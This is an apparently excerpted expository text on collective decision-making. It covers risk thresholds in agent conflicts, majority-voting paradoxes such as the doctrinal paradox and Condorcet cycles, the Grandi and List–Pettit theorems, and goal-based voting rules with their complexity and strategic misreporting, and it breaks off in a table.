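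Suppose a Monday delivery is worth 0.9 if the road is clear and 0.1 if it is icy, and the chance of ice is 10%. Its expected value is 0.82. A Tuesday delivery is certain to be worth 0.7. If the supplier accepts at most a 5% chance of an outcome below 0.2, it must reject Monday despite the higher expected value. The supplier would then conflict with a buyer that keeps only Monday.

Danielson uses such thresholds to supplement expected value, arguing that none of the proposed replacements for it performs consistently better. Unlike a rule that compares options, which always leaves at least one, a threshold can exclude them all. If Tuesday were just as icy, the supplier would have no permitted delivery day and an empty reasonable goal set, so the conflict test would pass trivially with the supplier first.

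One agent's threshold can also exclude another agent's goal. *Risk constraints in agent conflicts* (Boman and Ekenberg, 2000) considers coalitions whose members may veto each other's goals because of risk constraints. If the supplier vetoed Monday and the buyer vetoed Tuesday, no day would be left, even if each company's own rule permitted both days.

### Stability under narrower ranges

When several options are admissible, an analyst can narrow the ranges to look for a clearer result. Danielson's reason is that people give deliberately imprecise ranges, so values near the ends are probably less reliable than those in the middle. Contraction shrinks all the ranges towards a central point by a chosen percentage. If the central point is the midpoint, a 50% contraction narrows the buyer's range for Monday from 0.6–0.8 to 0.65–0.75.

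In the original example, Tuesday remains excluded when the utility and weight ranges are contracted. A 50% contraction of both raises Monday's smallest lead from 0.05 to about 0.15, so the buyer's choice of Monday does not depend on extreme values. Widening the ranges could bring Tuesday back. Lowering the bottom of the buyer's weight range from 0.7 to anything below 0.6 would be enough.

Ekenberg also shows how to build contraction into the decision rule itself. In one example, the agent takes the left branch if it has the higher expected value after a 50% contraction, and otherwise takes the right branch. Let Monday be the buyer's left branch and Tuesday its right, and let w again be a single number:

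| Weight of the buyer's estimates | Monday's lead with full ranges | Monday's lead after 50% contraction | Branch taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.025 to 0.175 | Monday |
| 0.4 | −0.10 to 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.11 | Tuesday |

At a weight of 0.5, the contraction selects Monday, and the buyer misses the truck. At 0.4, the estimates are inconclusive and, if anything, favor Monday. The buyer still chooses Tuesday because the right-hand branch covers undecided cases as well as those in which Tuesday is better, so the crate arrives. If the designer had put Tuesday on the left and Monday on the right, the buyer would have chosen Monday from the same estimates. When the estimates are this close, the default branch alone can determine whether the two companies meet. Designers who knew this could give both programs the same default.

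### Testing again after an update

Goals can enter or leave the reasonable goal set whenever an agent revises an estimate. Ekenberg therefore recommends repeating the test after every update to the information frames, since a conflicting pair may become conflict-free and a conflict-free pair may come into conflict. (Some goals can also be ruled out before the exact estimates are known.)

How an update changes the set depends on the rule. Troffaes points out that more precise information leaves a smaller set of options under maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance, but not necessarily under maximin or maximax. If the range for the coin's chance of heads narrowed from 28–70% to 50–70%, the maximin choice would change from bet 5 to bet 3, which the rule had previously excluded. Under such a rule, an update can add a goal that no earlier test included.

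More precise information does not always make agents safer from conflict, because it may remove goals from either side. Passing the test after an update also does not always mean that matters have improved. Suppose the buyer becomes less sure how much to trust its own estimates and widens the range of their weight from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.8. Monday's smallest lead falls to −0.05, Tuesday becomes admissible again, and the test passes with the supplier first. It passes only because the buyer knows less, and the buyer may still choose Monday.

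If both agents update their estimates after a missed delivery, the conflict can return with the days reversed. The buyer's rating of 0.6 to 0.8 for Monday makes sense only if it expects the crate to arrive that day. After a missed delivery, it might learn that the supplier comes on Tuesdays and cut its rating for Monday to between 0 and 0.1. With its other estimates unchanged, Tuesday would then lead by at least 0.1, and the buyer would switch. The supplier could learn from the same missed delivery that the buyer's dock is open on Mondays, revise its own estimates in the same way, and switch to Monday. Either update alone would end the conflict, so an analyst who tested the buyer's new frame against the supplier's old one would find the agents conflict-free in both orders, even though the crate would still not arrive if both had updated.

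## Majority votes on linked questions

A group that votes on several questions one at a time can adopt a plan that none of its members proposed and that nobody can carry out. Suppose three managers at the supplier plan a delivery by majority vote on three questions:

1. Should the crate go on Monday?
2. Should it go by truck?
3. Should the company hire a driver?

Three managers vote on whether to ship on Monday, whether to use a truck and whether to hire a driver. The company's own driver has Mondays off, so all three accept that sending a truck on Monday requires hiring a driver. The first manager wants to send a truck on Tuesday and the second wants to use the Monday train, neither of which needs an extra driver. The third wants to send a truck on Monday and hire someone to drive it. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, their ballots are (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1), and each ballot meets the condition.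 But two managers want Monday, two want a truck and two oppose hiring a driver, so the majority decision is (1,1,0), a truck on Monday with nobody to drive it.

Majority voting excludes no options in advance, unlike Ekenberg's decision rule, which caused conflict by doing so. The conflict here comes from combining the answers of three different majorities. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) uses the same three ballots to introduce a general definition of a paradox. An integrity constraint is a logical condition that every individual ballot meets and that the group's decision should meet too. A paradox occurs when the group's decision does not meet it.

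### Three problems with the same ballots

Two of the best-known problems in the theory of voting have exactly these ballots. Only the questions change:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delivery** | Monday? | By truck? | Hire a driver? |
| **Court** | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant breach it? | Is the defendant liable? |
| **Ranking of days** | Monday over Tuesday? | Tuesday over Wednesday? | Monday over Wednesday? |
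| First voter | no | yes | no |
| Second voter | yes | no | no |
| Third voter | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

The court case comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses it to introduce a general theorem. By legal doctrine, the defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Each of the three judges applies the doctrine correctly, yet the majorities find a contract, a breach and no liability. The court therefore has to go against one of its majorities. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on liability, but loses if they vote on the contract and the breach and derive the verdict from those results.

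Legal writers call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit prefer "discursive dilemma", because any group that reasons from shared premises can face it, even without a legal doctrine. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) reserve "discursive dilemma" for the more general case where voters also vote on the rule that links the premises to the conclusion. The distinction makes no difference when everyone accepts the rule, as the judges do. Liu and Xia trace a similar puzzle to the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson in the 1830s.

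In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has two votes out of three, so a group that based its decision on the majority votes on the premises would impose a sacrifice that every member had rejected.

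The Marquis de Condorcet described the ranking problem in 1785. In the table, the first voter ranks the days Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday. The second ranks them Wednesday, Monday, Tuesday, and the third ranks them Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday. One majority prefers Monday to Tuesday, another Tuesday to Wednesday, and a third Wednesday to Monday. Whichever day the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other day. Transitivity requires that if Monday ranks above Tuesday and Tuesday above Wednesday, then Monday ranks above Wednesday. Each voter's ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

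Grandi fits a fourth case, named after the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski, into the same framework. Suppose five voters choose between two parties, and each supports the party that shares their view on at least two of three issues. Two voters side with the Mountain Party on all three issues. The other three voters each side with it on a different issue and with the Plain Party on the remaining two. The Plain Party wins the election by three votes to two, although the Mountain Party's position has a three-to-two majority on every issue.

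### Winning combinations that nobody chose

In all these cases, no voter cast the winning combination of answers. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied such outcomes without assuming any constraint. Their paradox occurs when the combination that wins question by question receives the fewest votes of all possible combinations, or ties for the fewest. It can occur with just three voters. If they choose Democrats (D) and Republicans (R) for three offices in the combinations DDR, DRD and RDD, Democrats win every office by two votes to one, although nobody voted for DDD.

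This may be harmless, since a voter who chose DDR might be content with DDD, and the ballots don't show whether anyone objects. The result breaks an integrity constraint only if the voters had one. Grandi points out that an analyst can always invent a constraint that the ballots meet and the outcome breaks, such as "the decision must match somebody's ballot". But some constraints are real. If the three questions concern building projects and the budget covers only two, three voters who each approve two projects can still produce majorities for all three.

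An earlier draft of the article, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, proves a result that helps to explain why majorities choose such combinations. If each combination gains one point for every answer it shares with a ballot and loses one for every answer that differs, the combination that wins question by question always has the highest total over all the ballots. In the delivery example, the truck without a driver agrees with each manager on two questions out of three and scores 3, while each manager's own plan scores only 1. Majority voting therefore selects the plan closest to the ballots as a whole, whether or not that plan is feasible.

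The draft also shows that Condorcet's cycle is a special case of the multiple election paradox. If every voter has a transitive ranking, nobody votes for a circular combination of answers, so a circular majority result has no votes as a whole.

### Which constraints are safe

Whether majority voting can break a constraint depends on the constraint's logical form. A literal is a single answer, such as "Monday" or "not Monday". A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and it holds when at least one of them is true. The condition on the managers' ballots is a clause with three literals:

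¬Monday ∨ ¬truck ∨ driver

Grandi's theorem says that, for an odd number of voters, majority voting always preserves an integrity constraint exactly when the constraint is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses with at most two literals each. (A preserved constraint is one that the group's decision meets whenever all the ballots do.)

If every clause has at most two literals and every ballot meets every clause, the majority decision does too, because any two majorities share a voter. A decision meets a conjunction of clauses if it meets each one, so the clauses can be checked separately. If a clause has a single literal, every voter must agree with it, and so will the majority. If the majority decision broke a two-literal clause A ∨ B, one majority would have voted against A and another against B. Each majority contains at least (n + 1)/2 of the n voters, so their sizes add up to at least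 n + 1 and at least one voter belongs to both. That voter's ballot rejects both A and B and so breaks the clause, which contradicts the assumption that every ballot meets it.

Majorities on three questions need not have a voter in common. Suppose three voters consider the clause A ∨ B ∨ C, and one accepts only A, another only B and the third only C. Every ballot satisfies the clause, but two of the three voters reject each literal, so the majority decision rejects all three literals and violates the clause.

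The proof needs one last step, because a constraint can contain an unnecessary long clause. For example, (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ B ∨ C) is equivalent to A ∨ B, so it is safe. Grandi shows that if no rewriting removes all the long clauses, then some set of at least three answers breaks the constraint, although every smaller subset fits some permitted ballot. For the managers, the set is "Monday, truck, no driver". Suppose each of three voters reverses a different answer from the set and keeps the rest. Each voter has a permitted ballot, but every answer in the set still has a majority, so the result breaks the constraint. For a larger odd number of voters, the same three ballots repeat in rotation.

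By this test, the delivery rule "never deliver on both Monday and Tuesday" is safe because it is a clause with two literals, ¬Monday ∨ ¬Tuesday. An odd number of managers who all respect it can vote on each day separately without booking two deliveries. "Deliver on Monday or Tuesday" is safe too. But if Wednesday is also possible, "deliver on at least one of the three days" has three literals. If three managers each choose a different day, they will reject every day by two votes to one, and the crate will not be delivered.

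The number of voters should be odd to prevent ties. Suppose that two managers vote under the constraint "Monday or Tuesday". One votes for Monday only and the other for Tuesday only, so each day gets one vote out of two. If a tie counts as a rejection, the pair rejects both days and breaks the constraint, which would be safe with three voters.

Grandi concludes that groups should avoid majority voting when they decide several issues. The theorem supports a narrower warning, since many useful constraints, such as "if we send a truck, we need a driver", have only two literals. In practice, the difficulty may be writing down the right constraint. Grandi notes that choosing the issues and describing how they depend on each other is a serious obstacle for whoever designs the vote, and leaves room for manipulation.

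### The List and Pettit theorem

Grandi's theorem covers one voting rule and every possible constraint. List and Pettit asked whether any other rule would do better. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. No rule for combining their judgments meets all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible set of ballots, provided that each ballot is rational.
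- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if the members exchange ballots.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- **Rational results:** for each claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation and never both, and it accepts whatever follows logically from the claims it accepts.

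The proof for three people uses ballots like those of the judges. One person accepts both P and Q, another only P, and the third only Q. The claims "P", "Q" and "not both P and Q" then have two supporters each. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that it matters in the same way for all three claims, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept "P and Q" because it rejected "not both", but "P and Q" implies P, which it also rejected. The same proof works for larger odd groups if the remaining members split evenly between accepting both P and Q and rejecting both. In an even-sized group, "P and Q" can have exactly as many supporters as its negation, and the group must then accept both or neither.

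Many rules besides majority voting thus have this problem. Requiring two-thirds of the votes, or unanimity, also treats all members alike and all questions alike, so it must fail for some combinations of votes. Systematicity is the most disputable condition, and List and Pettit call it demanding. Under it, a court cannot treat liability as a conclusion and the contract as a premise, although lawyers think of them that way.

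### Ways out and what they cost

Since no rule meets every condition, a group that wants a workable decision has to give something up. The usual repairs lead to different results in the court case:

| Rule | Result for the three judges | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | liable | the majority against liability |
| Conclusion-based | not liable | a collective view on the contract and the breach |
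| Supermajority (more than two-thirds) | no decision on any question | an answer to every question |
| Distance-based | a tie between the three judges' ballots | deciding each question by its own votes alone |

Under a premise-based rule, the group votes on the premises and accepts whatever follows from them. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) names Pettit and the legal theorist Bruce Chapman as defenders of this rule. They argue that a public decision should rest on reasons the group has openly endorsed. In List and Pettit's terms, the rule gives up systematicity, and it can commit the group to a conclusion that everyone opposes, as in the safety device case. The group must also agree on which questions are the premises. One employee may judge the danger first and derive a view on the pay cut, while another is sure that the pay cut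 is wrong and concludes that one of the premises must be false.

A conclusion-based rule lets each member reason privately and counts only the final answers. The group never contradicts itself, but it can't explain its decision, which is a problem for a court that has to publish its reasons. The rule is sometimes the better choice for a group that only wants the right answer. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz compared it with the premise-based rule by how often each gives the right answer, and List extended their results.

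As an illustration, suppose each of three judges is right about each premise with probability 0.6, independently of the other premise and the other judges. The chance of a correct verdict is then:

| Facts of the case | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true (liable) | 42% | 30% |
| One premise true (not liable) | 77% | 85% |
| Neither premise true (not liable) | 88% | 93% |

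The conclusion-based court finds for the defendant more often, which helps when the defendant is not liable. List shows that the premise-based rule is always at least as good if the court must also be right about both premises. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2021) compares the two rules and a new one by their rates of false positives and false negatives. The premise-based rule performed best when both kinds of error counted equally.

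A group can avoid inconsistent results by accepting an answer only if a large enough majority supports it. With k questions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the voters guarantees consistency, so three questions require more than two-thirds. If three accepted answers contradicted each other, fewer than a third of the voters would have rejected each one. The voters who rejected at least one answer would then number fewer than the whole group, so somebody must have accepted all three, which no consistent voter would do.

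Requiring a supermajority leaves many questions unanswered. In the court case, every majority is exactly two-thirds, which is not enough, so the judges decide nothing. With 28 linked questions, an answer would need the support of more than 96% of the voters. List and Pettit think such a rule is attractive only where a group can function with some questions unanswered, and they warn that it would leave most groups unable to act.

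A distance-based rule considers only decisions that meet the constraint and picks the one that differs from the ballots on the fewest answers in total. The rule follows naturally from the scoring theorem of Brams and colleagues, which shows that ordinary majority voting picks the decision that agrees with the ballots on the most answers in total. The distance-based rule does the same among decisions that meet the constraint, so the two rules agree when the majority decision meets it.

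When the majority votes are inconsistent, the rule has to reverse some of them, and it tends to reverse narrow ones. Suppose seven judges hear the contract case. Three accept both premises, two accept only the contract and two accept only the breach. The premises each have a majority of five to two, while liability fails by four to three. The vote on liability is the narrowest, so the rule reverses it and the defendant is liable. If one judge accepts both premises and three accept each premise alone, the premises pass by only four to three and liability fails by six to one. The rule then reverses one of the premises, and the defendant is not liable. The rule is therefore less rigid than either of the court's usual procedures, but the answer on the contract now depends partly on votes about other questions. It also needs a way to break ties, because the two premises in the second case have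 equal majorities. The standard rule of this kind is the median rule. Liu and Xia list *The median rule in judgement aggregation* (2021), by Klaus Nehring and Marcus Pivato, among the proposed escapes from the paradox.

For rankings, minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all choose the option that beats every other in pairwise votes, if there is one, and differ only when there is a cycle. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) adds a method based on the algorithm Google used to rank web pages, which separates the options in a cycle by the size of their wins. None of these methods can choose between the days for the three voters who rank Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday in a circle, because each day wins once and loses once by the same margin.

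List and Pettit show that majority voting still gives consistent results if an odd number of voters can line up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose ballot is consistent. Discussion may bring voters closer to such an arrangement, though List and Pettit cite evidence that it can also polarize them. A group can also let a chair or a board settle any contradiction, as many companies do, though this treats members unequally. Brams and colleagues suggest that voters choose among whole combinations, by approving as many as they like or by ranking them. The number of combinations grows quickly, from eight with three yes-or-no questions to 1,024 with ten.

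### How often majorities contradict each other

List (2005), in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, presents a simple model of how often a group like the court would contradict itself. Each voter independently accepts both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither, with fixed probabilities. The 2002 version of the paper gives results such as these:

| Voters | Equal chances (25% each) | Both 26%, one only 25% each, neither 24% | Both 49%, one only 20% each, neither 11% | Both 51%, one only 20% each, neither 9% |
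|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| 11 | 22% | 24% | 36% | 34% |
| 51 | 25% | 31% | 55% | 44% |
| 201 | 25% | 37% | 61% | 39% |
| 1,501 | 25% | 61% | 78% | 22% |

If each voter independently has an even chance of accepting each of two premises, the majority votes of three voters contradict each other only when one voter accepts both premises, one accepts only the first and one accepts only the second. This happens in 6 of 64 equally likely cases, or about 9%. In a large group, each premise has an even chance of winning a majority, but only about a quarter of the voters accept both, so a majority almost always rejects the conclusion. The probability of a contradiction is therefore about a quarter, the chance that both premises pass.

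Any departure from equal chances matters more as the group grows. If, on average, more than half the voters accept each premise but fewer than half accept both, a contradiction becomes almost certain in a large enough group. If fewer than half accept at least one of the premises, or more than half accept both, the probability of a contradiction approaches zero. The last two columns are therefore almost the same for three voters but far apart for 1,501, although the share that accepts both premises differs by only two points.

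List concludes that a large group will almost certainly contradict itself if both premises are true and each voter is right about each of them with a probability above 0.5 but below about 0.71 (the square root of one half). Most voters will be right about each premise, but fewer than half will be right about both. With ten true premises, voters would need to be right about each one more than 93% of the time for the group to avoid contradicting itself.

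These results assume that a voter's judgments on the premises are independent of each other, which is doubtful when one outlook shapes several answers. A judge who is generally skeptical of the plaintiff may find both that there was no contract and that there was no breach. List acknowledges that strong dependence greatly reduces the probability of a contradiction. If each voter is either right about both premises or wrong about both, no contradiction can occur.

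Liu and Xia relaxed another assumption, that all voters have the same probabilities. In their model, an adversary assigns each voter's probabilities from a permitted set to make a contradiction as likely as possible. They proved that, as the number of voters grows, the probability of a contradiction either is zero, falls exponentially, falls in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some positive level. In one of their examples, each voter has a 64% or 70% chance of accepting both premises, and the probability of a contradiction falls exponentially. In another, the chance is 25% or 32%, and the probability does not vanish however many people vote. The theorem also settles cases that List had left open. For equal chances, it confirms that the probability does not vanish under the court's rule. Neither model shows how often real groups contradict themselves. Liu and Xia note that there is little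 data, because courts and similar bodies decide relatively few cases and often keep their votes private.

Condorcet's cycle seems to be rarer. If three voters each pick one of the six rankings of three options at random, they form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or under 6%. List shows that if voters are even slightly more likely to put the best option first than any other, the probability of a cycle among three options falls to zero as the electorate grows. The same slight competence makes a contradiction about two true premises almost certain. Cycles become more likely with more options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in a model with random preferences, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the options approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. But such a cycle may involve only unpopular options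 and leave a clear winner.

List finds a striking lack of evidence for cycles in large electorates. Some possible examples come from legislatures. In 1846, the US House of Representatives voted on whether a bill to fund negotiations should also ban slavery in land acquired from Mexico. According to the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction, majorities preferred the bill with the ban to the bill without it, the bill without the ban to no bill, and no bill to the bill with the ban. But Riker had to infer the members' preferences, and List cites a critique of several such supposed examples.

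The multiple election paradox appears in records of actual ballots. Brams and colleagues analyzed about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in November 1990, when Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. No voter chose the combination that won in the county. This is less surprising given that 28 yes-or-no questions allow more than 268 million combinations. The most common ballot, left blank on all 28 propositions, made up only 1.75% of the total, and ballots with "no" on all 28 made up 1.72%.

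Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are a fairer test. The county approved two and rejected the third, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen. It ranked fifth of the eight possible combinations, while 26% of voters had approved all three measures and 25% had rejected all three. The result broke no constraint the voters had stated, so it is a contradiction only if the measures depended on one another.

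When a group votes on only two questions, the two majorities must overlap, so at least one person voted for the winning combination, but the overlap can be small. In 1993, the House passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Only 18% of members, all of them Democrats, voted for both, while 36% supported only the trade agreement and 32% only the budget.

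## Votes on goals that can be met in several ways

A voter who would accept several different outcomes can't express this on a ballot that requires a yes or no to every question. Novaro and colleagues give the example of three friends, Ann, Barbara and Camille, who vote on whether to visit a church, a museum and a park. Ann wants to see all three and Barbara wants only the park. Camille wants to visit exactly one place but doesn't care which. If she votes for the museum alone, the museum and the park each win by two votes to one, and the group visits two places. Abstaining would not help Camille, because leaving any question blank would mean accepting some trip she doesn't want.

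In goal-based voting, which Novaro and colleagues introduced in 2018, each agent submits a logical formula instead of a list of answers. Camille's formula, with C, M and P for the three places, is

(C ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬P) ∨ (¬C ∧ M ∧ ¬P) ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬M ∧ P)

The formula must be consistent, so at least one outcome makes it true. The outcomes that make it true form the agent's goal set. With 1 for a visit and 0 for no visit, in the order church, museum, park, Ann's goal set is {111}, Barbara's is {001} and Camille's is {100, 010, 001}. The model has no integrity constraint, so every combination of answers is feasible. The agents decide every question together, whereas in Boolean games each agent controls some questions alone.

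### Three versions of majority rule

Novaro and colleagues define three majority rules for agents that submit goals instead of ballots. The first two give each agent one vote and divide it equally among the outcomes in its goal set. An agent's support for a place is the share of those outcomes that include it.

- **EMaj** (equal and even majority) accepts a place if its total support is at least half the number of agents, rounded up. With three agents, a place needs 2.
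- **TrueMaj** compares the total support for visiting a place with the total support for not visiting it, and the larger wins. If they are equal, it returns outcomes with both answers.
- **2sMaj** (two-step majority) first turns each goal into a single ballot, which includes a place only if more than half of the agent's acceptable outcomes do. It then takes an ordinary majority vote on these ballots.

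For the three friends, the support is:

| | Church | Museum | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Barbara** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Camille** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Total for** | 4/3 | 4/3 | 7/3 |
| **Total against** | 5/3 | 5/3 | 2/3 |

The park is the only place that reaches 2 and the only one with more support than opposition, so EMaj and TrueMaj both return 001. Under 2sMaj, Camille's goal becomes the ballot 000, since each place appears in only one of her three outcomes. Ann's and Barbara's votes are still enough to select the park, so the result is again 001. This outcome satisfies Barbara and Camille, whereas the vote with complete ballots satisfied nobody.

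The rules can also give different results. If Camille would accept the church alone, the museum alone, or the church and the park together, support for the church rises to 5/3. This is more than half of 3 but less than 2, so TrueMaj adds the church and EMaj does not. *Iterative Goal-Based Voting* (Ade, 2021) uses a version of EMaj that requires only more than half, and this version differs from TrueMaj only when there is a tie.

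### Outcomes that satisfy nobody

Camille's flexibility made the good result possible. If she wanted only the museum, each friend's goal would be met by just one outcome, and these outcomes would be 111, 001 and 010. The museum and the park would each have a support of 2 and the church 1, so all three rules would return 011, which meets none of the goals. Novaro and colleagues use this case to prove that their majority rules do not guarantee that even one agent will be satisfied. They consider this less important if the purpose of the vote is to find a compromise. The result does agree with each friend on two questions out of three, and no outcome could have satisfied more than one of them. But in the model a goal is either met or not, so an agent gains nothing from an outcome that only comes close to meeting its goal.

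Suppose all three friends have Camille's original goal, to visit exactly one place (this example does not come from Novaro and colleagues). Visiting any one of the three places would satisfy everyone. Yet each place gets a support of only 1/3 from each friend, or 1 in total, against 2 for not visiting it, so EMaj and TrueMaj reject all three. 2sMaj rejects them too, because it turns each friend's goal into the ballot 000. Under all three rules the friends go nowhere, which satisfies none of them, and this result cannot be explained as a compromise because their goals are identical.

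Ade gives a similar example, in which three agents each accept only 010 or 101. Every question ties. EMaj and 2sMaj treat a tie as a rejection and return 000, while TrueMaj returns all eight outcomes. The "exactly one place" case is worse for TrueMaj because it has no ties, so TrueMaj returns only 000.

The failure does not depend on the number of friends. If Camille traveled alone and planned her trip with any of these rules, she would stay at home. The contradiction arises within a single goal, rather than from differences between voters' answers as in the discursive dilemma. Dividing Camille's vote among 100, 010 and 001 has the same effect as giving three voters one of these ballots each. In line with Grandi's theorem, these voters would reject every place, just as three managers who each choose a different delivery day reject every day.

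### The cost of deciding each question separately

Seven conditions together single out TrueMaj:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equality | Replacing each agent with voters who each want one of its acceptable outcomes leaves the result unchanged, provided that all agents keep equal weight and each agent's outcomes share its weight equally. |
| Independence | The decision on a question depends only on how many of each agent's acceptable outcomes answer it yes and how many answer it no. |
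| Neutrality | The rule treats all questions alike. |
| Anonymity | The rule treats all agents alike. |
| Positive responsiveness | Extra support for an answer that is already winning or tied makes it the only winner. |
| Unanimity | If all the acceptable outcomes of all agents give the same answer to a question, the group gives that answer. |
| Duality | If every agent swaps yes and no throughout its goal, the result swaps them too. |

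Novaro and colleagues prove that a rule meets all seven exactly when it is TrueMaj. The proof extends Kenneth May's 1952 theorem about votes between two options. Equality allows the proof to replace the agents with voters who each want a single outcome. Independence and neutrality then mean that one function decides every question, and anonymity means that this function depends only on the number of yes votes. Unanimity fixes the result when all the votes are the same. Positive responsiveness means that adding yes votes can change the result only once, from no to yes, and duality places that change at half the votes.

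EMaj fails duality because it favors rejection, and 2sMaj fails equality, but both always give a single outcome. No rule that always gives a single outcome can satisfy both anonymity and duality. Suppose one of two agents wants to visit the church and the other doesn't. Reversing both goals swaps them between the agents, so anonymity requires the same outcome as before, while duality requires the opposite one.

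Unanimity can fail to protect a goal that every agent shares, because it applies to one question at a time. In the "exactly one place" case, some acceptable outcomes include the church and others don't, and the same is true of the museum and the park, so unanimity never applies. *From Individual Goals to Collective Decisions* (Novaro, Grandi and colleagues, 2018) states neutrality as the condition that the group must give two questions the same answer if every agent's counts are the same for both. All three places have the same counts, so a neutral rule that gives one answer to each question must accept all of them or none, which violates the shared goal of visiting exactly one.

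Dropping neutrality would help here. A version of EMaj that required a support of only 1 for the park would send the friends there. But independent rules can lead to unacceptable outcomes even without neutrality. Ade describes an agent who wants to go on holiday to either Spain or Italy, but not both, so its acceptable outcomes are 10 and 01. Another agent might want to visit both countries or neither, so its acceptable outcomes would be 11 and 00. For each agent, one acceptable outcome includes Spain and one does not, and likewise for Italy. An independent rule uses only those counts, so it must return the same result whether a group unanimously holds the first goal or the second. No outcome satisfies both goals, so the result is unacceptable for at least one of the two groups.

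Novaro and colleagues know that independence is controversial, but they think rules that decide each question separately are crucial for combining fairness with a definite result. Ade objects that an agent's questions may depend on each other and recommends approval voting for such cases.

### Rules that compare whole outcomes

The conjunction rule returns every outcome that satisfies all the agents. If no such outcome exists, it returns a default chosen in advance. The approval rule returns the outcomes that satisfy the largest number of agents. Therefore, whenever the goals can all be met together, both rules return only outcomes that satisfy every agent.

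The table compares the rules in four cases. In the last case, from Ade, three friends looking for a flat vote on whether it should have a balcony, be on the ground floor and have a shared living area. Ann accepts 100, 110 or 010; Betti accepts 110, 100, 011 or 001; and Clara accepts only 101.

| | Goals 111, 001 and 010 | All want exactly one place | All accept 010 or 101 | The three flatmates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
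| **EMaj** | 011 | 000 | 000 | 100 |
| **TrueMaj** | 011 | 000 | all eight outcomes | 100, 101 |
| **2sMaj** | 011 | 000 | 000 | 100 |
| **Conjunction** | the default | 100, 010, 001 | 010, 101 | the default |
| **Approval** | 111, 001, 010 | 100, 010, 001 | 010, 101 | 100, 110 |

The conjunction rule is of little use when agents disagree, which is when they most need a vote. No outcome satisfies all three flatmates, so the rule gives them the default, even if none of them wants it. Approval voting does better because both flats it returns satisfy Ann and Betti. TrueMaj does not settle whether the flat has a shared living area, which would determine whether Clara is satisfied or the other two are.

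Approval voting often fails to narrow the choice. When the goals are 111, 001 and 010, it returns all three outcomes, each of which satisfies one person. Novaro and colleagues consider the rule unsuitable for votes on many questions, where a large number of outcomes may each have only a few supporters. A group can add a tie-breaking rule, and if all the tied outcomes satisfy everyone, any such rule works. But the group has to apply it once for everyone. If each friend chose from the list and went straight there, they might end up in three different places, just as the supplier and the buyer can choose different days.

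### How hard it is to find the winner

A short formula can describe a huge goal set. For example, "Visit at least one of these 20 places" has 1,048,575 acceptable outcomes. The majority rules depend on the share of acceptable outcomes that include each place, which is very hard to compute in the worst case. Novaro and colleagues prove that all three rules are PP-hard, where PP (probabilistic polynomial time) is a class of problems that includes deciding whether more than half of all possible assignments make a formula true. The proof needs only one agent, because counting the outcomes in a single goal set is already hard.

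Finding the result of approval voting is also hard, but it belongs to a lower complexity class. A computer could do it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) if it could call a solver for NP problems a small number of times. NP problems are those whose solutions are easy to check. Finding the result of the conjunction rule is at least as hard as any NP problem. Novaro and colleagues prefer their majority rules, especially TrueMaj, even though the results are harder to compute.

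Agents could make the computation easier by listing their acceptable outcomes instead of submitting formulas. Novaro and colleagues point out that this would demand a lot of the agents, since the lists can grow exponentially with the number of questions. But these are worst-case results. Three friends voting on three places have only eight outcomes to consider and can work out any of the rules by hand.

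### Misreporting a goal

When every ballot is complete, a voter cannot gain by lying in a majority vote on separate questions. *Strategic Majoritarian Voting with Propositional Goals* (Novaro, Grandi and colleagues, 2019) shows that this no longer holds when agents submit goals. Under all three majority rules, an agent can sometimes gain by narrowing its reported goal to only some of the outcomes it accepts, or by widening it to include outcomes it doesn't accept.

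One of their examples concerns three organizers of a workshop, who vote on whether to publish proceedings, hold a poster session and book a nearby restaurant. The first wants all three, and the second wants only the posters. The third accepts 011, 100 or 000. If everyone is honest, the posters have a support of 7/3 and the other two proposals have 4/3 each, so TrueMaj returns 010. This satisfies the second organizer but not the third. If the third reports only 011, support for the restaurant rises to 2 and the result becomes 011, which the third accepts and the second does not. Novaro and colleagues also consider what happens when agents may use only certain kinds of formula:

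| Goals built only with | EMaj and TrueMaj | 2sMaj |
|---|---|---|
| "and" | lying never helps | lying never helps |
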